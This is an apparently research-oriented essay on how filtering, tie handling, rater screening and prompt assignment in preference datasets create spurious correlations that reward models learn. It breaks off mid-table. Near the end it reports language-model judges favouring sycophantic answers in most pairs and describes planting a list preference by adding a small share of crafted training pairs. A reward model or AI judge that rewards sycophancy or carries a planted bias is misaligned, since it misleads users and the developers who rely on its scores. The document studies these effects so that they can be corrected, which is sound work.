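Most teams clean their labels before training. They may drop comparisons if the raters disagreed, if an automatic judge disagreed with the rater, or if nobody saw much difference between the responses. Most of these filters depend on which response won, so the selection term added to the raters' log-odds can be nonzero. Some filters only make preferences look stronger than they are, while others make raters seem to care about something they don't.

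### Agreement with an automatic judge

A common filter shows each comparison to a language model or an existing reward model and keeps the human label only if this judge picks the same response. Let $p$ be the chance that a rater picks the first response and $q$ the chance that the judge does. If their errors are independent, a win by the first response survives with probability $q$ and a win by the second with probability $1-q$. The selection term is then the judge's own log-odds, and the log-odds in the kept data are

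$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose raters are indifferent to length and the judge picks the longer response 70% of the time. Out of 100 comparisons, the judge confirms 35 of the 50 wins by longer responses and 15 of the 50 wins by shorter ones. The longer response therefore wins 70% of the kept records, which is the judge's rate rather than the raters' 50%. If the raters instead prefer the shorter response 60% of the time, the judge confirms 28 of the 40 wins by longer responses and 18 of the 60 wins by shorter ones. The longer response then wins 61% of the kept records, so the filter reverses the raters' preference.

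The filter adds the judge's preference for quality to the labels, along with its bias. If raters and judge both give quality a weight of 1, and only the judge gives length a weight of 0.5, the kept labels have a weight of 2 on quality and 0.5 on length. Length had no weight in the human labels, and after filtering its weight relative to quality is half what it would be if the judge had done all the labelling.

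Many judges give the same verdict every time they see the same comparison. With such a judge, every surviving label matches the judge's verdict, and the rater's choice only determines whether the comparison stays. The 70% then describes how often the judge favours the longer response across comparisons, and the arithmetic is the same. A reward model trained on this data learns to imitate the judge on the comparisons where people tended to agree with it. The independence assumption can fail if the judge was trained on the labels it is checking. For example, a judge that had memorised all the labels would remove none of them and so add no bias.

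In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied a filter of this kind to five public DPO datasets. A reward model scored both responses, and the filter kept a pair only if the recorded winner scored higher. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded winner in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches are probably labelling errors, but a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the label or the reward model was wrong.

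Djuhera and colleagues also filtered on prompt quality, difficulty and the winning response's score. Models trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs scored slightly higher on average across 14 benchmarks than models trained on the best original dataset (54.2 against 54.0 for a Llama model, and 60.5 against 59.6 for a Qwen model). None of these benchmarks tests whether a model has learned to favour length. Information-seeking prompts made up 28.5% of the new dataset, compared with 48.6% of its largest source (or 38%, by another count in the same paper). Some of that drop came from combining sources, but they suspected that the filters had removed useful examples and relaxed the quality threshold to bring some back.

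Whether a judge filter adds a length effect depends on the judge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that language-model judges favour verbose answers, and that this bias differs from that of human annotators. *Diverging Preferences* reports how one judge treated refusals in response pairs that raters had disagreed about, using prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying one 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, and called the rest ties. If raters were evenly split, keeping only the labels this judge confirmed would give the complying response 79% of the wins.

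A softer alternative to filtering is to give more weight to comparisons on which automatic judges are confident. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried this on a test set for reward models. They asked two large language models to vote ten times each on every pair and weighted the pair by how consistent the votes were. Weighting did not make the test better at predicting which reward models would pick good responses in practice. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the votes gave more weight to pairs that are easy for large models.

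### Agreement among raters

Requiring several raters to agree has a similar effect. If three raters each independently choose the longer response 60% of the time, all three choose it in 21.6% of comparisons, and all three choose the shorter one in 6.4%. If the team keeps only these unanimous comparisons, the longer response is preferred in 77% of them.

The log-odds have tripled. If all raters have the same chance of choosing a given response, the log-odds triple for every comparison. Each feature's weight triples, and a feature the raters don't care about keeps a weight of zero. The reward model learns the right ranking but exaggerates the gaps between rewards. During policy training, tripling the reward has the same effect as cutting the penalty $\tau$ to a third, so the policy moves further from the reference model and has more room to exploit any other errors in the reward.

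HelpSteer3-Preference uses a milder filter, keeping the three scores that agree best. If five annotators could score only +1 or −1, at least three would always agree, so the rule would record the majority's choice. If each annotator independently had a 60% chance of preferring a response, the recorded label would favour it 68% of the time.

Keeping only unanimous comparisons can create a preference that is absent on average when raters have different tastes. Suppose every panel has one rater who chooses the longer response 90% of the time and two who choose it 30% of the time. On average, they choose the longer response 50% of the time. But all three choose it in $0.9\times0.3\times0.3=8.1\%$ of comparisons and the shorter one in $0.1\times0.7\times0.7=4.9\%$, so the longer response is preferred in 62% of the unanimous comparisons. Any rater can remove a comparison by dissenting, and the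 rater with the strongest preference removes the most comparisons that would have gone the other way.

This result depends on how the team forms its panels. If it draws all three raters at random from one mixed pool for each comparison, only the pool's average matters, and 60% becomes 77% as before. The average is not enough to predict the result when panels have a fixed make-up, such as one expert and two crowdworkers, or when a whole panel comes from a group with its own tastes.

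Requiring unanimity also removes many of the comparisons that show where tastes differ. Three raters who are each equally likely to choose either response will all agree 25% of the time, while three who each favour the same response 90% of the time will all agree 73% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* found that verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements it examined in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the samples with high disagreement, so its users would have missed much of this evidence that people want responses of different lengths.

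### Filters on the size of the gap

Other filters keep a comparison only if a reward model scores one response clearly higher than the other, usually on the grounds that models learn little from pairs with similar scores. *Finding the Sweet Spot* reports that training worked poorly when the winner's reward was only slightly higher than the loser's.

A filter that depends only on the size of the score gap has a selection term of zero, but it can still make quality and length correlate in the comparisons that remain. If the gaps in quality and length are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the reward model's score is quality plus half of length, then keeping the half of comparisons with the largest score gaps gives a correlation of 0.24. Keeping only the top quarter raises it to 0.41. Pairing the best response with the worst has a similar effect.

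Some teams do the reverse and select hard pairs, whose reward gaps are small, as in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025). In the example above, keeping the half with the smallest gaps gives a correlation of −0.67, because a better response gets nearly the same score only if it is shorter. If a new reward model measures quality imperfectly, keeping large-gap pairs would therefore give length a spurious positive weight, and keeping small-gap pairs would give it a spurious negative one.

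A filter that keeps a pair only if a reward model scores the recorded winner higher by some margin is also using the reward model as a judge. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) notes that a length bias in the reward model would corrupt the selection. It tries to prevent this by balancing the reward model's training data between pairs where the winner is longer and pairs where it is shorter, and by adding a length term to the loss.

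### Dropped ties and forced choices

A rater's judgement that two responses are equally good, or nearly so, is part of the label. Whether dropping these comparisons biases the reward model depends on how raters decide to call a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares two standard models of this decision, both extensions of the Bradley–Terry model.

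Davidson's model, from 1970, adds ties without changing the ratio of wins to losses. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains that it preserves Luce's axiom, the assumption about choice from which the Bradley–Terry model follows. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a rater calls a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. Let $d$ be the reward gap between the two responses, and let $\nu \ge 1$ set how common ties are in Rao and Kupper's model. The odds that the first response won, once the ties are gone, are

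$$\text{Davidson:}\quad \frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{P(y_2\succ y_1)} = e^{d}$$

$$\text{Rao–Kupper:}\quad \frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{P(y_2\succ y_1)} = e^{d}\cdot\frac{1+\nu e^{d}}{e^{d}+\nu}$$

In Davidson's model, the odds of choosing one response over the other are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, so dropping ties does no harm. In Rao and Kupper's model, the odds contain an extra factor whose log is the selection term. The table shows both models for a reward gap of 1. The tie parameters follow Chen, Yang and colleagues, so equally good responses tie half the time. At this gap, a Bradley–Terry rater would choose the better response 73% of the time if ties were not allowed.

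| | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties split by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 39% | 47% | 14% | 73% | 62% |
| Rao–Kupper | 48% | 42% | 11% | 81% | 68% |

Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties makes small gaps look about 1.5 times as large and adds at most 1.1 to large ones. Two equally good responses still win half the time each, so the filter doesn't create a preference between them. But the gaps are no longer additive. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, the kept labels imply a gap of 1.47 for each pair, but 2.80 between A and C instead of 2.94. A Bradley–Terry reward model assumes additive gaps, so it can only approximate all three. The same reasoning applies when a team discards "slightly better" labels, which in effect raises the threshold for calling a winner.

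Both models assume that raters treat the two responses alike when they call ties. If they don't, dropping ties can produce a length effect directly. For example, suppose the longer response is slightly better in 50 comparisons and the shorter one in another 50. If raters call 10 ties in the first group and 20 in the second, perhaps because a short answer's advantage is easier to miss, the longer response wins 40 of the remaining 70 comparisons, or 57%.

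Dropping ties also discards information about surface features. By the information formula from the previous section, a comparison between equally good responses of different lengths gives 2.4 times as much information about the weight on length as one with the same length gap and a reward gap of 2. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds such ties to the training data to reduce reliance on spurious features.

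Forcing raters to choose shrinks the gaps instead. Liu, Ge and Zhu proved in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) that if raters follow Rao and Kupper's model and break ties at random, the learned gaps are too small even with unlimited data. With $\nu=3$, as in the table, a gap can shrink by at most 0.51. Counting each tie as half a win and half a loss has the same effect on average. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), earlier work on ranking chatbots treated ties this way.

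However, raters who have to choose may not choose at random. If they would call half of all equally good pairs ties, split the other half evenly, and break 70% of the ties in favour of the longer response, the longer response wins 60% of the pairs. By the definition used here, this is a real preference, but it is so slight that the raters would have reported a tie if the interface had offered that option.

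Teams drop ties because this tends to improve results. Chen, Yang and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored their quality automatically. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores to make a near-tie. Ordinary DPO worked best on clear pairs alone. A similar experiment on summaries gave the same result, but better scores don't rule out a spurious correlation.

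### Testing agreement filters on summaries

Gooding and Mansoor ran an early direct test of filtering by agreement in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They started from 64,832 human judgements of paired summaries of Reddit posts and kept the pairs that more than one person had judged. From these they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced mix of agreement levels, and one sampled at random.

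They trained a reward model on each set and used each model to score summaries of news articles that experts had already rated on four qualities. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' scores and the experts' ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
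| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Compared with the mixed set, the highest-agreement set gave weaker links to coherence and relevance but a much stronger link to factual consistency. The mixed set also produced the most accurate reward model when tested on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons. The lowest-agreement set did worst on all four qualities, so discarding very noisy labels may still make sense.

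If the raters had been like-minded and the filter had only exaggerated their preferences, the balance between qualities should have stayed roughly the same. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, which lets a reward model succeed by relying on superficial differences. Obviously better summaries also tend to be better in several ways at once, so the filtered set may contain few trade-offs between qualities.

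The evidence is thin, however. The random and mixed sets had a similar spread of agreement, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. If sets this similar can differ by that much, the 0.19 gap in coherence between the highest-agreement and mixed sets could be largely due to chance. The experiment also covered only summaries and didn't measure whether any reward model had learned to favour length.

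### Do reward models notice disagreement?

*Diverging Preferences* found that a reward model can give quite different scores to two responses even when people disagree about which is better, so dropping contested comparisons may not be harmless. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on combined ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when most called a tie.

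The researchers also tested whether a small reward gap could identify the most contested comparisons. They measured this with AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. Six ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Keeping all the raters' labels instead of combining them didn't help, so filtering can't be the only cause. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each response did better, with the versions the paper recommends scoring 0.58 to 0.65, so the text contains some clues about disagreement that an ordinary reward model doesn't use.

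A language-model judge would not reliably filter out these contested comparisons either. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 74% of contested comparisons and 73% of those on which raters agreed. If a team filters with such a judge, many contested comparisons will stay in the dataset with labels that reflect the judge's preferences.

### The case for filtering by reward models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest results in favour of filtering. The team at Skywork AI collected 40 million public preference pairs. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them, using search engines and other tools where needed. The team trained a "gold" reward model on the verified labels alone and a second reward model on labels from language models that had seen similar human-labelled examples.

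These models then filtered the rest of the data. A pair stayed if the gold model agreed with its recorded winner and either the second reward model or a group of language-model judges did too. About 26 million pairs survived. The team also tried reusing discarded pairs by swapping the winner and the loser.

To find out whether this procedure amplified biases, the team asked human judges to assess random samples of the kept and reversed pairs. The judges agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. When the team filtered with two older reward models instead, the figures were 71% and 60%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that their filter reduces spurious correlations.

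The check shows that the new filter produces labels closer to people's judgements than the older models did. It also puts a loose upper bound on how far the filter could have distorted the win rate for any one feature. If people would choose the longer response in 500 of 1,000 kept pairs, 86% agreement means that 140 labels differ from their choices. If half of those errors favour each side, the longer response still wins 50% of the pairs. If all 140 favour the longer response, it wins 64%, and the agreement rate is still 86%. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would need to count how many of the disagreements favour the longer response, but they report no breakdown by length or any other feature.

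Even perfect agreement wouldn't rule out a spurious correlation, since length could still predict the winner by correlating with quality. People's judgements may also depend on length for reasons other than quality. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared several features of AI responses and, after accounting for the prompt, the model and the order of presentation, found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings. A filter with the same tendency would score well on a test of agreement with people.

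When the filter is used to reverse labels as well as remove them, any pair the models agree on ends up with the winner they chose, whatever its original label was. The result then depends on how well the models learned from the verified labels, which seem to matter a great deal. After eight rounds of an earlier stage of the project, filtering with human guidance gave an average benchmark score of 79.0, compared with 74.2 for filtering by models alone and 72.2 for no filtering.

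More direct evidence comes from RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. On its hardest part, where style favours the wrong answer, the team's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 49.3% of the time and the new one 86.5%. The new model relies less on style, but it was also trained on far more data and on carefully verified labels. To isolate the filter's effect, the team would have to train one copy of the same model on a filtered sample of the automatically curated data and another on an equally large unfiltered sample, then compare the two models' scores on the hardest part.

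## How much depends on who the raters are?

Teams recruit a pool of raters, usually test them and drop those who do badly, and then divide the prompts among the rest. Recruitment changes whose taste the dataset measures. If most of the pool likes long answers, the reward model will learn to score them higher. That reflects a real preference, though perhaps not one the eventual users share. Screening and assignment can also create a correlation that matches no rater's taste.

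### Who gets recruited

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the people whose rankings trained InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none were 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. InstructGPT was trained on its raters' preferences, which may differ from those of a retired user in another country.

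To isolate the effect of recruitment, researchers need different pools of raters to judge the same items. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, using 25,500 news comments and three pools of Americans: people who identify as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither. Five raters from each pool rated each comment's toxicity on a four-point scale. The African American pool's average rating differed from the third pool's by at least a point on about 12% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's average differed from the third pool's by that much about as often.

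These disagreements went in both directions, so the pools looked almost identical overall. The third pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.99 times those of the African American pool. Comments that mentioned one of the identity groups made up 71% of the large disagreements but only 49% of the cases where the averages matched. With five ratings per pool, chance would produce some large gaps, especially on comments that are hard to judge.

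### Screening raters by agreement

Before hiring labellers, the InstructGPT team compared how candidates ranked responses and flagged sensitive text with how the researchers did. It aimed for at least 75% agreement on each test, but it also considered other criteria and made the final choice subjectively. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with experts as a standard criterion for keeping labellers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that researchers sometimes use high agreement to select a group of "super raters".

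This screening selects on labels, because a candidate's later labels enter the dataset only if their test labels resembled the researchers'. Suppose half of the candidates share the researchers' taste and agree with them 80% of the time, while the other half prefer shorter answers and agree 70% of the time. If passing requires at least 75% agreement on 40 comparisons, 84% of the first group and 31% of the second pass, so the first group makes up 73% of the final pool. If the first group chooses the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the second group 40%, screening raises the overall rate of choosing the longer answer from 50% to 55%.

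Like recruitment, the screening described so far only changes whose taste the team measures. But if the team also trains on the labels from the screening test, the data will contain a correlation that reflects no rater's preference. Suppose the test has four pairs of equally good answers, and the researchers chose the longer one each time. Every candidate is indifferent to length and chooses at random, and those who match at least three of the researchers' choices pass. The test labels of those who pass favour the longer answer 80% of the time on average, only because the test selected people who happened to choose it. On later comparisons, the same people choose the longer answer about 50% of the time.

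Teams that keep checking raters during a project can run into this problem, because they inspect labels they also intend to use. It affects only the inspected labels, so the harm is small if a team checks 50 labels out of 1,000. But small checks aren't very informative. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) calculates how many labels an expert would need to inspect to tell a careful rater from a careless one. On three of its four datasets, even the best possible test needed 100 to 500 labels per rater.

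One reason is that agreement mixes care with shared taste. In their model, a rater judges a share $\eta$ of comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Let $p$ be the chance that the rater prefers the first response when paying attention, and $p_e$ the chance that the expert does. They agree with probability

$$\tfrac12 + 2\eta\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(p_e-\tfrac12\big)$$

Suppose the expert has a favourite in every pair. Anna pays attention 80% of the time, when she picks the expert's favourite 95% of the time, and she chooses at random otherwise. Ben always pays attention, but he likes shorter answers and picks the expert's favourite only 70% of the time. Anna therefore agrees with the expert on 86% of comparisons, and a 75% cutoff for agreement would keep her and remove Ben, although he is the more careful rater.

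Liu, Wang and colleagues propose giving raters some comparisons twice and checking whether their answers match. If a rater's careful answers match 95% of the time, Ben scores 95% and Anna 86%, so this test ranks them correctly. However, it relies on careless raters answering at random. A rater who always picks the longer response without reading either would score 100%.

Screening raters for consistency can also shift the labels in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest, so dropping inconsistent raters would make the dataset stricter. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores may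 come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

A screening test can at least leave out questions on which tastes differ. Goyal and colleagues required raters to answer 50 questions with 75% accuracy, but excluded ambiguous examples about the identity groups in their study because they didn't want to impose a correct answer on those.

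### Which raters get which prompts

The way raters are assigned to prompts can create a false correlation even if every rater is careful and the team keeps every label. Suppose half of the raters like length and the other half don't care about it. When two answers are equally good, a rater who likes length favours the longer one by 1 unit of log-odds, and so picks it 73% of the time. On coding prompts, the longer answer is also better, perhaps because it handles errors, and this adds 1 unit in its favour for every rater. On everyday prompts, length and quality are unrelated.

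If a team assigns prompts at random, coding and everyday prompts both get an even mix of raters. But the team has good reason to send coding prompts to programmers. If programmers tend to prefer longer responses, raters with that preference might supply 90% of the coding labels and only 10% of the everyday labels.

| | Longer answer wins, random assignment | Longer answer wins, coding sent to programmers | Credit for length, random assignment | Credit for length, coding sent to programmers |
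|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts | 81% | 87% | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Everyday prompts | 62% | 52% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The credit for length is the log-odds in favour of the longer answer, minus the 1 unit that quality contributes on coding prompts. A flexible reward model that measures quality perfectly would learn these values. Sending the coding prompts to programmers doubles the credit for length on coding prompts and nearly removes it on everyday ones, although no rater's preference for length depends on the prompt. A language model trained on this reward would get too much credit for padding its code.

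The problem is easy to miss because longer code really is better in this example, so a developer who saw it win 87% of the time could easily attribute the entire win rate to quality. Letting raters write their own prompts has similar results, because they in effect assign themselves to prompts.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref avoids the assignment problem when comparing its two pools, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. Jha (2026) used it in *Whose Gold?* to measure how much the choice of pool matters. Raters within a pool often disagreed, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these comparisons and chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. In most of the other disagreements, one pool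 picked a winner and the other called a tie.

Yet both pools ranked the six language models in the dataset identically. Jha shows that this is weak evidence that the pool doesn't matter for rankings. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and most of the six models were further apart than that. Two were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the ranking would have an 86% chance of changing, and with twenty a change would be almost certain.

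Accurate average ratings for each language model are not enough to train a reward model, because it learns from individual comparisons. Suppose one language model writes long answers and another writes short ones, and both answer the same 50 coding prompts and 50 everyday prompts. Experts prefer the long answer on 30 coding prompts and 20 everyday prompts, while crowdworkers do the reverse. Both pools rate the two models as equally good overall, but a reward model trained on the experts' labels would learn to favour long answers to coding prompts, and one trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn to favour short ones.

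Jha didn't train any reward models, and describes the effect on them as a conjecture. Goyal and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on each of their three pools' labels. On HateCheck, a test of hate-speech detection, the classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the third pool's and 0.71 for the African American pool's. On news comments, the order was reversed. So pools with similar averages can produce different models, although some of the difference may come from randomness in training, since there was only one classifier per pool.

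It is also unclear how much of the disagreement in MultiPref reflects a difference between experts and crowdworkers. If all the raters were interchangeable, and each picked the better response 66% of the time, called a tie 18% of the time and picked the worse response 16% of the time, two raters would disagree on 51% of comparisons. That is close to the 50% that Jha reports for pairs of experts. When the experts were unanimous and the crowdworkers were too, the two groups' verdicts would differ 21% of the time, and they would choose opposite winners 9% of the time. Both figures are close to the real ones, even though the groups in this example are identical.

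Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the true rate of chance disagreement could be quite different. MultiPref has the data to settle this. If the pools are interchangeable, an expert and a crowdworker should disagree about as often as two members of the same pool, averaged over the two pools. More disagreement than that would show a real difference between the pools.

Jha found that three language-model judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. This could be a sign that the two groups judge differently, but it could also be because the experts' labels are noisier. Either way, filtering MultiPref with one of these judges would tend to remove more of the experts' labels than the crowdworkers'.

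### What a dataset can show about its raters

Few public datasets allow even this much checking. In PRISM, each participant rated responses in their own conversations, so no two people rated the same item. If a participant gives a long answer a low rating, the reason may be the participant's taste or something about that prompt and those responses.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found evidence of both in PRISM. On average, answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The effect was 1.7 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, and it grew with prompt length. Someone who writes long prompts could therefore seem to like long answers more than other people do.

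Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length, and these differences were stable across conversations. But most participants had only about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's taste well. Information about a participant improved predictions of that person's other choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant improved them by 1.11 points.

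HelpSteer2 provides even less information about its raters. Jha points out that the public release contains combined scores for each response but no rater identities. If long code answers score well, nobody outside the project can tell whether most raters liked them or whether a few raters who prefer long answers judged most of the code.

Community Alignment identifies its raters, and many of them judged enough conversations to be studied individually. Movva and colleagues fitted a model in which the effect of each response feature can vary by rater. They assumed that these effects follow a normal distribution and estimated how far they spread around the average.

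Raters differed most over paragraphs and bulleted lists. On average, using paragraphs instead of lists lowered a response's win rate by 48 points. But the effect varied between raters, with a standard deviation of 0.42 in log-odds, about twice that of the next most divisive feature. The model implies that about 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, and a reward model that learns one effect for everyone would get the direction wrong for them.

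That 18% is an estimate from the fitted distribution, not a count of people. Some raters may also have favoured paragraphs because they had asked for essays or letters. When Movva and colleagues learned the effect separately for each rater from up to 16 conversations, AUROC on that rater's other choices rose by at most 1.1%. As in PRISM, people's tastes differ, but knowing an individual's taste adds little to predictions based on the average.

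### Pooling different tastes

A single reward model has to combine these different tastes into one ranking. The model has no information about which kind of rater made each comparison, so the Borda count result of Siththaranjan and colleagues applies. The model ranks responses by their average chance of winning against other responses, which can place one response above another that most raters prefer.

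Suppose a prompt has three responses with the same content: a bulleted list, a few short paragraphs, and an unbroken block of text. 60% of the raters rank them in that order. The other 40% dislike lists, so they rank the paragraphs first, the block second, and the list last.

| | Beats list | Beats paragraphs | Beats block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short paragraphs | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
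| Unbroken block | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The list beats each alternative with 60% of the vote, but the reward model scores the short paragraphs higher because every rater prefers them to the block. If the team had left out the block, which no rater likes best, the list would have scored highest with the same rater preferences.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. The survey also reports Dai and Fleisig's objection to the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of responses, and these change as it trains. This difference limits how much of voting theory applies, but it makes the dependence on the available alternatives more worrying, since developers often change the models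 that write the responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling is harmless if differences between raters act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The reward model then ranks responses by their average value to raters. A taste for lists violates this condition because it raises the value of every list at once. In general, no method can recover average values from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't show how strongly the rater preferred one response to the other.

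The Borda result assumes that the same mix of raters judges every pair. If the team had sent every comparison involving the list to people who dislike lists, the list would have lost every time, and the reward model would have ranked it last. The ranking would then depend on how the team assigned comparisons to raters as well as on the raters' tastes.

### Does a rater's state matter?

The same person may also judge differently on different days. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained stress prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from stressed raters, and stress raises a comforting response's chance of winning by $\delta$, then its overall win rate rises by $f\delta$. With $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, a comforting response that was otherwise evenly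 matched would win 53% of the time, and the reward model would learn to score it 0.12 higher than its alternative.

More labels won't remove this shift if stress keeps pushing choices in the same direction. Raters who work under the same conditions may also give similar answers, which makes a large pool less informative than it looks. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't make it larger.

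The arithmetic is sound, but everything specific to preference data is conjecture, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. They chose the values of $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation for illustration. The evidence that this kind of work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive material. There is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot output, and none that stress makes them prefer comforting responses.

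If stress does make raters favor comforting responses, their preference is real but temporary, because they would choose the comforting response even over one of equal quality. It becomes an assignment problem if stress depends on the prompts. Raters who work through a batch of prompts about suicide or abuse may be most distressed while judging those prompts, so the reward model would learn to value comfort there more than the same raters would when less distressed. Alternatively, people may simply value comfort more when the subject is distressing. A team could separate these explanations by mixing the distressing prompts randomly among the others and checking whether raters judge the same comparison differently after several distressing prompts in a row.

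## Do reward models exploit these correlations?

A correlation in a preference dataset does harm only if the reward model learns it. Reward models do learn to score several surface features highly, including some that people judging the same text don't favour. It is far less certain how much of this comes from the collection procedure, because raters may actually like a feature, and a reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model it starts from.

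### Five features, changed one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to rewrite answers into 100 pairs meant to differ only in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The four reward models were all trained on the Skywork dataset, a mixture of public preference data.

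The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs on structure, but in more than half on jargon and vagueness. The average disagreement rate over all five features was 39.4%.

Some of this disagreement would occur even with a perfect reward model. Suppose each rater picks the jargon version of every pair 55% of the time. A reward model that had learned this exactly would always score the jargon version slightly higher, but a majority of three raters would choose it in only 57% of pairs, so the model would disagree with the majority in the other 43%. Disagreement rates above 50% are harder to attribute to noisy votes. However, the measure counts a tie as a vote against the altered version, which raises the disagreement whenever the model scores that version higher.

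The correlations are better evidence because noisy votes pull a correlation towards zero but don't change its sign. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's. The average hides differences between features, since people liked lists about as often as the reward models did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one response had list structure, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

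The training labels favoured jargon more than people did when they compared responses that differed only in jargon, which is the pattern a spurious correlation would produce. Such a correlation could have arisen through quality, if good answers to technical questions use more technical terms, or through a selection rule. The two sets of labels also came from different raters, who may have had different tastes. The paper doesn't separate these possibilities, so it traces the reward models' reliance on jargon to the training labels but not to a step in collecting them.

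It is doubtful that vagueness even correlates with the labels. The paper singles out structure and jargon as features that the labels favoured, so label counts alone don't seem to explain why the reward models scored vague answers so highly.

Three proprietary language models that the study also tested as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A team that used such judges to label its comparisons would introduce that preference into the dataset.

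### How can a small imbalance become a strong reliance?

Part of the amplification comes from turning odds into scores. If raters prefer jargon in 54.4% of comparisons between equally good answers, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly scores the answer with jargon 0.18 higher. Raters would still choose the plain answer 45.6% of the time, but anyone who picks the higher-scoring answer will choose jargon every time.

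A reward model can also give a feature more weight than the labels warrant, because it measures quality imperfectly and uses correlated features to compensate, as the earlier calculations showed. An overall imbalance can poorly predict what the reward model has learned about a rare feature.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this last effect in *From Lists to Emojis* by adding a preference for lists to the training data. They took a version of UltraFeedback, removed every comparison that contained a list, and then added a few pairs in which a response with a list beat the same response without one. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs of this kind.

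| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | 0% | 0.14% | 0.35% | 0.70% | 1.40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
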